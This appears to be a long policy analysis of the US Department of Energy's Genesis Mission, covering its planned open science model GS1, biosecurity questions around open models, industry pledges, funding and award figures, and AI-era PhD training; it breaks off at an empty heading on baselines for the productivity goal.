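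GS1 will also run approved tools in isolated environments and record what it does, and people will approve decisions that involve safety, security, publication or the use of resources. These rules are clearer than the DOE's plans for agents on the wider platform.

According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company will obtain the computing power, prepare the data and train the model, while scientists at the laboratories will supply material, define the tasks and judge the results. The laboratories would therefore lead on the science but not build the model, which is a smaller role than Gil's argument suggests. The division may still be sensible, because Arcee has trained large models before and the laboratories know how to recognize a sound result.

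The Department of Energy (2026) opened its application portal in August. It gave the first contributors a deadline one week after the launch and asked for their data two weeks after that. Only teams whose data was already clean and free of legal complications could realistically meet those dates. More rounds are due about every three months.

The Department of Energy (DOE) plans to release GS1's weights, a technical report, and some public workbenches and demonstrations. It has not promised the full training data, so GS1 may not count as fully open source. An undated DOE fact sheet describes a planned library of models from all 17 national laboratories but gives no sizes or results. The 18 projects that DOE added in October are also meant to advance AI for science itself, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

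### Can public institutions afford to compete?

A respectable model costs less than one might expect. Arcee built Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, for about $20 million (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). That is not much more than the $14.2 million the DOE is putting into GridFM 2.0. But Trinity Large is not among the leading open models, and a cheap model would save no money if scientists didn't want to use it.

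Skilled people may be harder to find than the money. Participants in February described a shortage of research software engineers, who understand both a science and the computing it needs, and said universities struggle to keep them. Companies can usually pay more. The laboratories' interesting problems and unusual instruments will attract some people, but probably not enough to build several large models at once.

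### Will general models make specialised ones unnecessary?

General-purpose models are beginning to do specialised work. OpenAI reported in November that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 (about 11%) attached to their targets in laboratory tests, according to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*. The rate was about 16% for Chai-2, a model built to design antibodies, in its developer's tests. The two companies used different targets and kinds of protein, so these figures can't show which model is better. Still, a general model's ability to do this at all is impressive, and it weakens the case for building a special model for every field.

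Specialised models still have large advantages when the task is narrow and has to run millions of times. For example, HEAT-ML finishes a heat calculation in milliseconds, and using a huge language model for it would be impractical. The IFP, a think tank that analysed the mission's first challenges, argues that off-the-shelf language models alone will not be enough to meet them.

Most likely, a general model will plan the work and use specialised models as tools. Laboratories could then lead in the tools even if companies keep their lead in the planner. GS1 is riskier than a specialised model because it is meant to be the planner. By the time it is released, closed models may do the same work better without any special training, and GS1 would then depend on its openness to attract users.

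### Could open biological models be misused?

The case against open models is strongest in biology. A model that helps design a treatment might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) makes this point about both cyber and biological capabilities. It also reports a British government estimate that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. If the lag in biology is similar, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model could appear in a downloadable one within a year.

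Evo 2's developers tried to reduce the risk by excluding the DNA of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested this safeguard by retraining the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It could also pick out mutations that help the Covid-19 virus evade immunity, though only slightly better than chance. The safeguard is therefore fairly easy to undo, but the restored ability was weak.

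Turning a prediction into a working virus also takes laboratory skills and manufactured DNA, and many DNA suppliers screen their orders. Open models help the much larger number of people who work on vaccines and diagnosis. These are good reasons to publish most biological models, but they get weaker as models improve and AI agents take over more of the laboratory work.

The DOE could publish its lower-risk models and keep the most dangerous ones on its platform, where it vets users. It would have to decide before releasing each model, because it could not recall the weights afterwards. GS1's initial areas are simulation, experimental analysis, old scientific software, materials and energy, so the first release may mostly avoid the problem. But the DOE lists biology among the fields it hopes the wider initiative will serve. Soon after the president signed the order, LawAI, a legal research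 organisation, argued that the mission was a good opportunity to modernize oversight of such research.

### Dependence on companies

Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies giving the mission AI tools and computing credits. This help gets researchers started quickly, but a team that has built two years of work around one company's model will have difficulty when the credits run out. If the team had used an open-weight model, it could keep it and move it to another machine.

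Open weights remove only some of the dependence. The mission still buys its chips from AMD and Nvidia and relies on Arcee to train its first general model. Companies also decide whether to release new open models. By Raschka's measure, Meta's open Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the best closed model when Meta released it in 2024. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's online service. Scientists can still use the old Llama weights, but those weights would fall further behind as new models come out.

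The risk of losing access is a reason for the public to keep paying for at least one capable open model, even if it never becomes the best. The DOE could fall back on that model if a supplier raised its prices or withdrew a product. The DOE might also get better terms from companies, because they would know it could switch.

### How does openness fit the platform's security rules?

The White House's executive order does not require open models. It lists "open scientific datasets" among the platform's data, alongside proprietary and government collections. The DOE must structure its partnerships to "maximize public benefit", but also protect the security of federal research. The platform must meet rules on classified information, cybersecurity and the security of its suppliers. Outside users must pass "the highest standards of vetting", and those who get data or computing must comply with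 privacy and export-control law.

These rules can coexist with open models if the DOE keeps the restricted data separate. Contributions to GS1 must first pass the department's release review. The public application form collects only descriptions, so applicants submit no scientific data at that stage. Reviewers then check each proposal, including who has rights to the material and how others may handle it. Once GS1 is public, a weapons laboratory could download it and train its own copy on classified data inside a closed network.

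The laboratory could not publish that copy. Models sometimes memorize parts of their training data, and a user may be able to extract them, so the new weights need the same protection as the data. The same applies to copies trained on patient records or a company's trade secrets. The DOE would end up with one public model and many private versions of it, and some of the best improvements might never reach the public.

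Export controls create a practical problem for universities because they can cover sharing sensitive technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as well as sending it abroad. They generally don't apply to information that is already public. A foreign doctoral student who might fail the vetting for the platform could therefore still use a published model without permission from the DOE. A student in China could use the model too, and some people in Washington will object to that. According to Mozilla, the government debated a ban on open models this summer and decided against one.

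The order also requires the DOE to set clear policies on who owns the results, including inventions that come from experiments directed by AI. If an agent built on a company's model uses a university's data to choose an alloy, and a robot at a national laboratory makes it, all three institutions could claim a share. At the February meeting, participants called negotiations over intellectual property one of the slowest parts of working together, and asked for standard agreements with a default rule on ownership. They praised a partnership between IBM and the University of Illinois because its open-source approach leaves less to negotiate.

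Some university participants also said it was unclear what the mission expected from them and what they would get in return. The plans for GS1 partly address this, since contributors will get early access to test the model and credit when it is released. But neither the DOE nor Arcee specified the licence in its announcement, and the licence will determine whether a university can publish a modified version or a start-up can sell one.

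## Who pays for the mission, and does other research lose money to it?

Taxpayers fund almost all of the Genesis Mission's research awards, mostly through the DOE's ordinary budget. Companies have pledged computing time, AI tools and other help with a stated value of $2.5 billion. Congress has kept the DOE's science budget roughly flat since the mission began, so other research has probably lost some money to it. There are few published figures on how much, and they are not very reliable.

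### The first awards

The DOE made its first big awards for the mission in December 2025, two months before it published the challenges. They totaled more than $320 million, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), and paid for the American Science Cloud and three other initiatives. The money came from a 2025 tax law and other appropriations. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that most of it went to national laboratories, including $30 million to Argonne.

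In March 2026 the DOE opened a $293 million competition for teams that would use AI on 21 of the challenges. The call for proposals on Grants.gov came from the Office of Science, which Gil oversees, and five other offices, which deal with critical minerals, nuclear energy, electricity, environmental clean-up, and hydrocarbons and geothermal energy.

Much of this money was not new. Most of it came out of the DOE's regular annual budget, according to IFP, and some went to efforts the Office of Science was already funding. The national laboratories also contributed from their discretionary research funds. Bringing an existing DOE project into the mission makes the mission bigger without increasing the country's research spending.

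### Phase I and Phase II

The competition offered two kinds of award. A Phase I team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work, and a Phase II team gets $6 million to $15 million. Agarwal quotes these amounts from *Science* magazine in *Many AAU Institutions Among DOE’s First Genesis Awards for AI Driven Science*, an article for the Association of American Universities (AAU). In Phase I, a team has to show that its way of combining AI with research works and that the science is sound. If it succeeds, it can apply for Phase II. Larger teams could apply for Phase II directly.

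In July the Department of Energy selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. All were in Phase I except Prometheus, the nuclear power project at Idaho National Laboratory. Penn State, one of the partners, describes it as the first Phase II award. Prometheus gets $60 million over three years, four times the usual maximum. The department warned that selection did not commit it to pay, and that it could still cancel an award during negotiations.

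On 8 October the Department of Energy announced six more Phase I awards and 12 more Phase II awards. The Phase II awards total $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. One went to a team at the University of California San Diego that wants to make the database of known structures of RNA, a relative of DNA that carries out many tasks in cells, five times larger and train AI models on it. A similar approach worked for AlphaFold.

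Phase I teams that want to continue must apply for Phase II by 17 December, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's page on the call. That is less than five months after the DOE selected most of them, and they had to negotiate their awards before they could start. Most teams will therefore have to apply before they finish the nine months of work that would show whether they deserve more funding.

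The DOE will also need a lot more money. If one in ten of the roughly 280 Phase I teams won a Phase II award of average size, the total would be about $370 million, more than the entire March call. The DOE also plans a second competition for new teams in fiscal 2027, according to the call.

### How hard was it to win?

The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, which it says was twice the response to any comparable call in its history. It selected 297 projects, or about 6% based on 5,000 submissions.

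The success rate for full proposals may be higher. Teams had until 28 April to submit either a complete Phase I application or a letter of intent for Phase II. Complete Phase II applications were not due until 19 May, so the 5,000 submissions seem to include letters. If 1,000 of them were letters, for example, about 7% of the Phase I applications succeeded. Calculating the Phase II rate would require knowing how many of the teams that sent letters went on to apply.

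The DOE also reports 297 winning projects, one more than July's 278 and October's 18 combined. The missing project may be GridFM 2.0, the $14.2 million power grid project that Brookhaven announced in September. That would also explain why Ian Buck of Nvidia spoke of 14 Phase II efforts in the company's December post, which EconoTimes covered. They would be the 12 from October, plus Prometheus and GridFM 2.0.

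The average award is harder to estimate. The call offered $293 million, which is just under $1 million for each of the 297 projects. But Gil said in July that the DOE was providing over $250 million for the first awards, according to AIP's *THE WEEK OF JULY 27, 2026* (2026). October's $159 million brings the total to at least $409 million, or about $1.4 million per project, so the DOE has either added money or is counting on future budgets to pay for the later years of the longer projects. Most teams get less than either average, because about 95% are in Phase I, where awards are $750,000 at most.

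### MIT's share

MIT researchers take part in 15 Phase I projects and lead six of them. Chemical engineer Martin Bazant leads one of the projects listed by MIT News, a search for better ways to separate rare earth elements with electricity. Cristina Rea of the Plasma Science and Fusion Center leads another that, judging by its title, will apply what an AI model learns from fusion simulations to real experiments. The research centre of turbine maker GE Vernova leads a project on designing rotating blades with generative AI, in which MIT is a partner.

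MIT was still negotiating the awards in July, but at the Phase I limits of $500,000 to $750,000 each, the fifteen projects would total roughly $7.5 million to $11.3 million. MIT will get less, because it shares every project with partners.

The October awards may be worth more to the university. MIT leads one of the 12 Phase II projects, and an average Phase II award is larger than the most that all 15 Phase I projects could bring in together. MIT's project will use AI to speed up calculations of how quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, hold together. MIT is also working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems and Nvidia on another Phase II project, a digital twin of the SPARC fusion machine. Gil said in the Nvidia post that the twin should help SPARC reach energy gain within weeks or months of starting up.

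### What have the companies given?

The Genesis Mission Consortium has grown from about 40 members in July to around 70 now, Gil told Wilkinson (2026) in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The stated value of their contributions rose from over $800 million in July to $2.5 billion in November.

AIP's *THE WEEK OF OCT 12, 2026* (2026) reports that 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. These three pledges make up about two thirds of the Consortium's total.

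Little or none of the $2.5 billion seems to be cash. The DOE describes all of it as AI tools and computing resources, and Wilkinson lists computing, access to models and tokens among the contributions. Google's $40 million consists of tokens and cloud credits. Nvidia's pledge also includes staff and expertise. A laboratory can't use contributions of this kind to pay graduate students or buy microscopes.

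The DOE does not seem to have explained how it arrives at the $2.5 billion. The obvious method is to use list prices, but these vary widely. A credit of $10 million would buy 200 billion output tokens at the $50 per million that Anthropic listed for Claude Fable 5, or about 2.3 trillion at the $4.40 listed for the Chinese open model GLM-5.2. Running a model also costs a company less than it charges customers, especially on chips that would otherwise sit idle. The contributions may therefore cost the companies much less than $2.5 billion, though they could still be worth the full amount to laboratories that would otherwise have bought the same services.

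Nvidia will deliver its $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year. If all the partners spread their $2.5 billion over five years, it would come to $500 million a year, about 6% of the annual budget of the offices under Gil.

In return, the companies gain access to a large group of expert users. Nvidia takes part in more than 170 Phase I projects and every Phase II project, so scientists at many institutions will learn to use its chips and software, and some will buy them when the free computing runs out. The companies can also see where their products fail on difficult scientific problems. Some public money goes to industry too, since 157 companies take part in the projects the DOE selected in July, though these are not necessarily the companies that made the pledges.

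Gil already seems concerned about the cost. In the Nvidia post, he estimated that the national laboratories would have to get about 75% of their tokens from open models to keep costs down. The laboratories employ 40,000 scientists and engineers, so donated credits might not last long if most of them used AI agents every day.

### What is in the White House's $5 billion?

In July the White House announced that commitments to the mission had passed $5 billion. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee the same day that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies. Agarwal wrote that it was unclear where the $5 billion was coming from.

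The table lists the main sums that agencies and companies have announced.

| Source | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| DOE, December 2025 | More than $320 million | Awards, mostly to national laboratories |
| DOE, July 2026 | More than $250 million | 278 research awards |
| DOE, October 2026 | $159 million | 12 Phase II awards |
| Department of Defense | Over $200 million for fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027 | Planned commitments |
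| NASA | Over $100 million over the next few years | An estimate by its administrator |
| Consortium | $2.5 billion | Mostly computing and AI tools |

The government sums that were public in July, excluding the DOE's awards from the previous December, total about $1.85 billion. The remaining $3 billion or so may include money from NSF and the National Institutes of Health, contributions from companies, or grants the agencies would have made anyway. The largest item, the Defense Department's $1.3 billion, is for fiscal 2027, for which Congress had not passed a budget by late November.

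If an agency pays for its commitment out of its existing budget, the mission takes money from the agency's other research. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, warned about this in April. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, he argued that the mission should be one part of a larger federal research programme and should not replace the work of other agencies.

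Kratsios told the House committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. House appropriators, the members who draft the spending bills, backed cuts of 20% for NSF and 17% for NASA's science programmes. The Senate's draft would give both a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

### The DOE's science budget

The DOE's scientists have not received a large new budget for the mission. The Office of Science had about $8.2 billion a year when the mission began. For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress gave all the offices under Gil $8.26 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The two figures don't cover exactly the same offices, but they suggest the total hardly changed.

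The president asked for $8.38 billion for fiscal 2027, an increase of $116 million, but within that total the Office of Science would lose $1.261 billion. The Energy Sciences Coalition, a group of universities, scientific societies and companies, urged Congress to reject the cut and give the office $9.5 billion, according to the AAU, a coalition member.

If both figures start from the same 2026 budget, the other offices under Gil would gain almost $1.4 billion. Most of that would presumably go to the DOE's AI and quantum office, for which the White House requested $1.2 billion. Some of the change could be only in how the budget is divided, because the new office might take over computing programmes that the Office of Science runs now. But a change of that size would probably leave less money for scientists whose work doesn't involve AI or quantum computing.

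The request would also cut spending on two of the four fields that Gil named at MIT. According to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), biological and environmental research would fall from $854 million to $396 million, and fusion from about $806 million to $755 million. The House bill would give each $800 million. The biology programme also covers environmental science, which may be where the White House wanted to save, but it is still odd to promise faster progress in biology while proposing to more than halve the DOE's main budget for it.

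Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office. In November, Senate appropriators proposed capping funding for Genesis Mission work at about $468 million, divided among three DOE offices. The House committee supports the mission but has asked for more detail about its costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

The DOE is spending at 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Gil told Wilkinson that a shortage of money is keeping the mission from having the impact it should. He has spent months making the case for it to members of both parties, and said that the mission could not achieve all it aims to unless Congress adopted it as its own.

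### Is the mission taking money from other research?

Scientists began to worry that other research would lose money when the DOE reorganized in late 2025. Adrian Cho, a science journalist, reported that the DOE might create new offices for AI and fusion from parts of the Office of Science. A longtime observer of the DOE told Cho anonymously that the country could not abandon the rest of science. Gil told the House committee that December that the new offices would complement basic research and not compete with it.

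The Energy Sciences Coalition (2025) supported up to $5 billion in separate, additional funding for AI, quantum science, fusion and microelectronics, but only after Congress had met the core needs of the Office of Science.

The most specific claims about lost grants come from the blog of Granted AI, which sells software to grant applicants. In *DOE’s AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, Griffin (2026) wrote that the DOE was moving nearly 10% of the Office of Science's budget to the mission and that nuclear physics grants had fallen by 18%, to $196 million. Three days later, on the same blog, Almeida (2026) wrote that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories were losing roughly a third of their programme budgets. Almeida added that the DOE had moved the money internally, without an order from Congress, which had rejected a proposed cut of 7%.

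The figure of nearly 10% looks too high, unless it includes other spending on AI. Griffin put the Office of Science's budget at $8.4 billion, so nearly 10% would be about $800 million. The December awards and the March call came to $613 million, and some of that was from the tax law and from other offices. The two figures for nuclear physics may both be right, because one seems to be for grants and the other for laboratory budgets.

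A fairly small transfer can cause large cuts for researchers. High energy physics, the study of fundamental particles, has a budget of $1.235 billion, but only $431 million goes to research, according to slides from the DOE Office of Science (2026). The rest pays for running big facilities and building new ones, which are hard to cut halfway through a project. If the DOE moved 5% of the total to the mission and took it all from research, research funding would fall by 14%. If it moved 10%, research would lose 29%. Nuclear physics may divide its money differently, but it also has large machines to run.

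Budgets from before and after the mission will be hard to compare because the Office of Science is merging its high energy physics and nuclear physics offices, as AIP reports.

In November, Zhang asked Gil about the complaints, and Gil disputed the claim that his office was diverting research funds. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as diverting. The awards still pay for science, and some go to fields whose researchers say they are losing out. MIT's Phase II project on quarks is in nuclear and particle physics, as are at least two of the Phase I projects that MIT leads. If the DOE cuts a physicist's grant and then gives the physicist's team a similar sum to do related work with AI, the field as a whole hasn't lost funding.

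The budget is nearly flat, so new awards displace other spending unless extra money pays for them. The tax law provided some extra money, and other DOE offices helped fund the March call. The rest probably came from research that the Office of Science would otherwise have funded. Physicists who can use AI may win some of it back, but only about one submission in 17 succeeded, and a Phase I award lasts nine months, much too short to support a doctoral student through a degree. Groups that mainly need a technician or more instrument time have less chance of recovering it.

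## How are scientists to be trained for work with AI?

Gil told the MIT audience that young scientists need expertise in both their own field and AI. The Genesis Mission's main step towards this is a fellowship for about 100 PhD students, which opened for applications in October 2026 and has no fellows yet. The DOE also wants to help train 100,000 people within a decade, and in July it was still working out how. Experiments suggest that people who let AI do a task for them learn less from it, which counts against the popular idea of shortening degrees by handing the tedious work to AI.

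There is a fairly strong case for training scientists in both AI and their own field. For example, a student building a surrogate model of a fusion plasma may not notice that a prediction breaks the laws of physics if she knows only AI. If she knows only plasma physics, she may not realise that a promising design is far outside the model's training data, where surrogates are least reliable.

### A PhD in four years

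The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) describes a fellowship that would pay for four-year doctorates combining AI with a science or engineering subject. Each fellow would also do two research placements, one at a national laboratory or other DOE facility and one in a company. In the announcement, Gil described the aim as a workforce "fluent in both" the basic sciences and AI.

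The DOE Office of Science's call for proposals, *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026), invites universities to design the programmes and offers five awards of $20 million each. Universities have until 12 January 2027 to apply, and students can't apply to the DOE directly. The fellows' research must relate to the mission's challenges.

If the five universities share the places equally, each will train 20 fellows at $1 million per fellow, or $250,000 a year. The National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship pays students $37,000 a year and gives their university another $16,000. Most of the DOE's money must therefore be for other things, presumably new courses, supervision, research costs and the placements.

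Only $20 million of the $100 million is planned for fiscal 2027, and the rest depends on Congress. A student who starts in autumn 2027 and finishes in 2031 will need Congress to fund the fellowship in several more budgets. By then, Gil's five-year deadline for the national laboratories to double their productivity will have passed, so the fellowship can't contribute much to that goal.

Four years is also short. American science PhDs usually take five or six, and most don't include two placements or a second subject. If each placement lasted six months, a fellow would have three years for all her courses and her thesis.

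The DOE knows that this is a problem. At an online town hall on 24 September, it asked universities how to balance depth in AI against depth in the science, and what to do about students who need longer than four years (DOE Office of Science, *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot Program Virtual Town Hall Registration*). It published the call two weeks later, so it had little time to act on the answers.

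Running a pilot first is sensible, since five universities can try five designs. But the results will be hard to interpret. The DOE also asked at the town hall how to find students who would thrive in such an intensive programme. If the universities choose those students and they all finish on time, that won't show that ordinary students could do the same.

### Who are the 100,000?

The target of 100,000 goes back at least to January 2026, when the Department of Energy (DOE) asked for advice on training. Its *Genesis Mission Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) stated that the country would need to train 100,000 American scientists and engineers over the next decade. Gil gave Axios the same number in March. The DOE now promises only to help prepare "science and technology professionals". That wording could include technicians, and people whose training the DOE only partly supports.

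Training 100,000 people at the fellowship's $1 million each would cost $100 billion, or about 12 years of the entire budget of the offices under Gil. Nearly all of them will need much cheaper training. The January request proposed new bachelor's and master's programmes that combine AI with a science, which would be a more realistic way to reach 10,000 people a year. The number doesn't mean much until the DOE decides what counts as trained, which could be anything from a short online certificate to a PhD.

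The DOE received more than 270 responses, totaling over 1,100 pages. The AAU, which represents leading research universities, supported the joint degrees and suggested that universities design courses with industry. It argued that the degrees would attract students by showing them real scientific work early, and would help employers hire the best of them. This is plausible, but the AAU's members would also receive much of the money.

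### The early-career awards

On the day it announced the fellowship, the Department of Energy (2026) selected 67 early-career scientists to receive a combined $96 million. University researchers will get about $875,000 each over five years, and researchers at the national laboratories about $2.75 million. Forty-eight of the scientists work at universities and 19 at the laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). Laboratory researchers will therefore get more than half of the money, though they make up fewer than a third of the recipients.

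These awards are useful, but they are not a new training programme for AI. The DOE has made them since 2010, and they also cover subjects such as fusion and quantum science. It has made 1,238 in total, or about 73 a year, so this year's 67 is slightly below average.

A university award comes to $175,000 a year, enough for a new professor to take on a student or two. Unlike a Phase I award, it lasts long enough for a student to finish a PhD.

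### What the universities asked for

At the February summit, the Department of Energy asked senior people from universities and philanthropies how to train scientists quickly. Department staff wrote the anonymous summary with the help of AI tools, and readers can't easily tell from it how many people supported each idea. Most participants led institutions, and students might have had different priorities.

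Participants thought that university courses change too slowly, partly because professors have to agree on them. They wanted short courses that students could combine into a degree, and cheap online programmes like Georgia Tech's online master's. They also wanted training for professors, many of whom have never used AI in their research. Some suggested involving ABET, which accredits engineering degrees, because it is harder for a department to ignore a proposal from its accreditor than one from a colleague.

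One suggestion was that a graduate's preparation for work should be about 70% general skills, such as problem-solving and communication, and 30% technical skills. The split is a guess, but the idea makes sense because AI tools change every few months. A student who mastered one tool in 2024 would have had to learn several others since.

Participants warned that research teams don't work when scientists hand their data to computer scientists and wait for an answer. They preferred people with deep knowledge of one subject and a working knowledge of the other. Two professors from different departments could together supervise a student learning both.

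Many groups also proposed joint posts at a university and a national laboratory, or stays of one to two years. A more ambitious idea was a "Genesis Corps" of fellows and software engineers who would rotate between laboratories, universities and companies. Its model was Match Day, when new American doctors learn which hospital will train them. Howard University, Berkeley Lab and several others suggested similar staff exchanges in their replies to the January request.

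Participants also wanted faster access to the DOE's supercomputers, as well as practice systems where students could make mistakes before moving to a large machine. They suggested giving researchers computing time in return for sharing good data.

That would help with a problem the DOE can't solve directly, because it doesn't control university promotions. Universities promote people mainly for their own publications, so a young scientist who spends a year cleaning a dataset for everyone else may have little that counts toward promotion. AI specialists have a similar difficulty, because computer scientists may not see much novelty in applying a known method to a problem in chemistry. But computing time is valuable to researchers whether or not a promotion committee values their work.

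### Do people learn less when they use AI?

Some participants suggested that students could finish degrees sooner if AI did the tedious parts. Whether this would work depends on how much students learn from those parts.

One of the most relevant experiments comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Some were randomly given an AI assistant, and everyone was then tested without it. The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance.

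People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code. The groups were small, and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may simply have been more interested in learning. The test also came straight after the tasks, and the programmers might have caught up with more practice.

A larger experiment, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), found a similar problem among nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems, but when they then took an exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A second version of the chatbot gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. Students who used it did 127% better in practice and about as well on the exam as students without AI.

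The best test of Gil's plan would be to follow PhD students over several years, and neither experiment did that. But both found that people can finish the work without learning from it, and both suggest that AI does much less harm when it explains or gives hints. This is a difficulty for four-year PhDs, because a fellow under time pressure has a strong reason to ask for the answer.

MIT has been working on the same problem. Its president's letter, *AI and education* (Kornbluth, 2026), called the opportunities and risks of AI a "watershed" for the university. Chandrakasan, the provost who interviewed Gil, and two other MIT leaders set up a committee on the problem in January. The committee's final report (MIT, 2026) came out in August.

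In a passage that MIT News reproduces, the committee argued that "knowledge is built through cognitive friction". One of its examples was adjusting an experiment repeatedly until it works. A busy student would like to hand such work over to AI, so universities would have to decide which tedious tasks teach something. Finding out why a simulation crashed often does, while reformatting a bibliography probably doesn't.

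The committee also recommended changes to how teachers judge understanding. Higher Ed Dive reports that it wants students to write by hand in class at the start of a project, with regular deadlines and feedback at each later stage. A teacher who has seen the early work can tell more easily whether the student understands the final version. The committee opposed limits on the number of top grades, because competition for them would tempt students to rely more on AI. Harvard, by contrast, will cap As for undergraduates from autumn 2027, mainly out of concern about grade inflation.

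MIT has left the detailed rules on AI use to its teachers. Levy (2026), in *AI use policy and resources for instructors*, asked them to make clear to students which uses of AI are appropriate in each class, and offered sessions on writing such a policy. A physics teacher could, for example, ban AI for a derivation and require it for analysing data.

Clear rules may not be enough. In *Fall 2026 Recommendations for AI in Higher Education*, Fonseca draws on experience teaching in Lisbon and reports that more students than ever are getting perfect marks, and more are getting very low ones. Others pass but can't use the material the following semester. Fonseca thinks the main problem is motivation, because students work for the grade and AI can now get it for them. This is one teacher's experience, and AI may not be the only cause, but the pattern fits the results of the experiments.

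### Learning at the machine

Jorg Scholvin of MIT.nano spoke at the Nano Summit about hands-on training in shared facilities. MIT.nano has cleanrooms, laboratories with heavily filtered air where researchers make devices so small that a speck of dust can ruin them. Few research groups could afford such equipment, so students from many departments train on the same machines.

Suppose a student wants to etch a channel 100 nanometres deep into a silicon wafer. An AI model can suggest the gas, the power and the time, but the etching rate also depends on the particular machine, what the last user did in it and how much of the wafer is exposed. The student etches a test piece, measures a depth of 120 nanometres and shortens the time. If the next channel is also the wrong depth, she has to work out whether the fault is in the recipe, the machine or her measurement.

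AI can save time and money by reducing the number of test pieces. But a scientist in training needs the experience of being wrong about a measurement to judge the data that AI models learn from, and AI can't easily provide it.

Autonomous laboratories may eventually do much of the routine work, and then fewer scientists would need manual laboratory skills. Someone will still have to design the experiments, repair the robots and notice when a machine is producing nonsense. The fellowship's placement at a DOE facility is therefore useful, provided that fellows run the instruments and don't spend the whole time at a screen.

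### Places, visas and pay

Professors pay many of their PhD students out of research grants, so there are fewer places when grants shrink. Griffin's figures for nuclear physics, if right, imply that grants there fell by about $43 million. Assuming half of that would have paid for students, at $100,000 a year each, the field lost about 215 places. The fellowship adds about 100 across all of science.

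It is also only for domestic students, while people on temporary visas earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science. Fewer may come in future. New enrolment of international students fell by 17% in autumn 2025, according to a survey by the Institute of International Education. That September, Trump also introduced a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new H-1B visa applications for skilled workers outside the country. The fee was more than a year's salary for a young researcher whom a university might hire on that visa.

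The DOE could make up for some of this by persuading more Americans to do PhDs. Participants at the February summit discussed how to do that and mainly pointed to money, saying that low stipends put off talented students and that a PhD doesn't clearly lead to a well-paid job. The median American computer and information research scientist earned about $141,000 a year in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is nearly four times the National Science Foundation's stipend, and the leading AI companies pay much more.

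Participants suggested giving money directly to students, so they depend less on a professor's grant, and letting companies pay for degrees in return for a period of work. They also asked for ten-year federal commitments, long enough to outlast a PhD and keep technical staff. The fellowship has a firm plan for only one year of funding, and its required company placement will introduce every fellow to an employer that can probably pay more than a university or national laboratory.

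## Could American research become twice as productive in ten years?

American research could easily become twice as productive by some measures, but it probably won't by the one economists take most seriously. The DOE has promised a doubling but doesn't seem to have published a measure or a baseline, so nobody can say yet what would count as success in 2035. AI has already sped up parts of mathematics by far more than a factor of two, because a computer can check a proof. In most other sciences, researchers have to make and test things, and that work has sped up much less.

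### What did the DOE promise?

*Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), a Department of Energy press release from the day Trump signed the order, states that the goal is to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a ...", which means by November 2035. In his letter to staff, Gil gave the national laboratories half that time, until November 2030.

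Officials have since applied the goal to different things. The Department of Energy applies it to "American research and innovation" on the mission's website. Gil applied it to "America's trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine" at an Amazon event, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*. Gil's version is much more ambitious, because most of the trillion dollars pays for companies to develop products such as cars, drugs and software.

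The offices under Gil spend about $8.3 billion a year, or 0.8% of the trillion dollars the country spends on research. If everything they fund became twice as productive and nothing else changed, national research output would rise by less than 1%. The goal therefore depends almost entirely on what companies and universities do with AI, and many of them would use it without the mission. Even if American research did become twice as productive, it would be hard to tell how much the DOE had contributed.

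"Productivity and impact" is also ambiguous. A laboratory that got twice as many results per dollar, each twice as useful, would produce four times as much value per dollar. The DOE presumably means that the total should double, but it hasn't explained how to combine the two.

### Is there a baseline?

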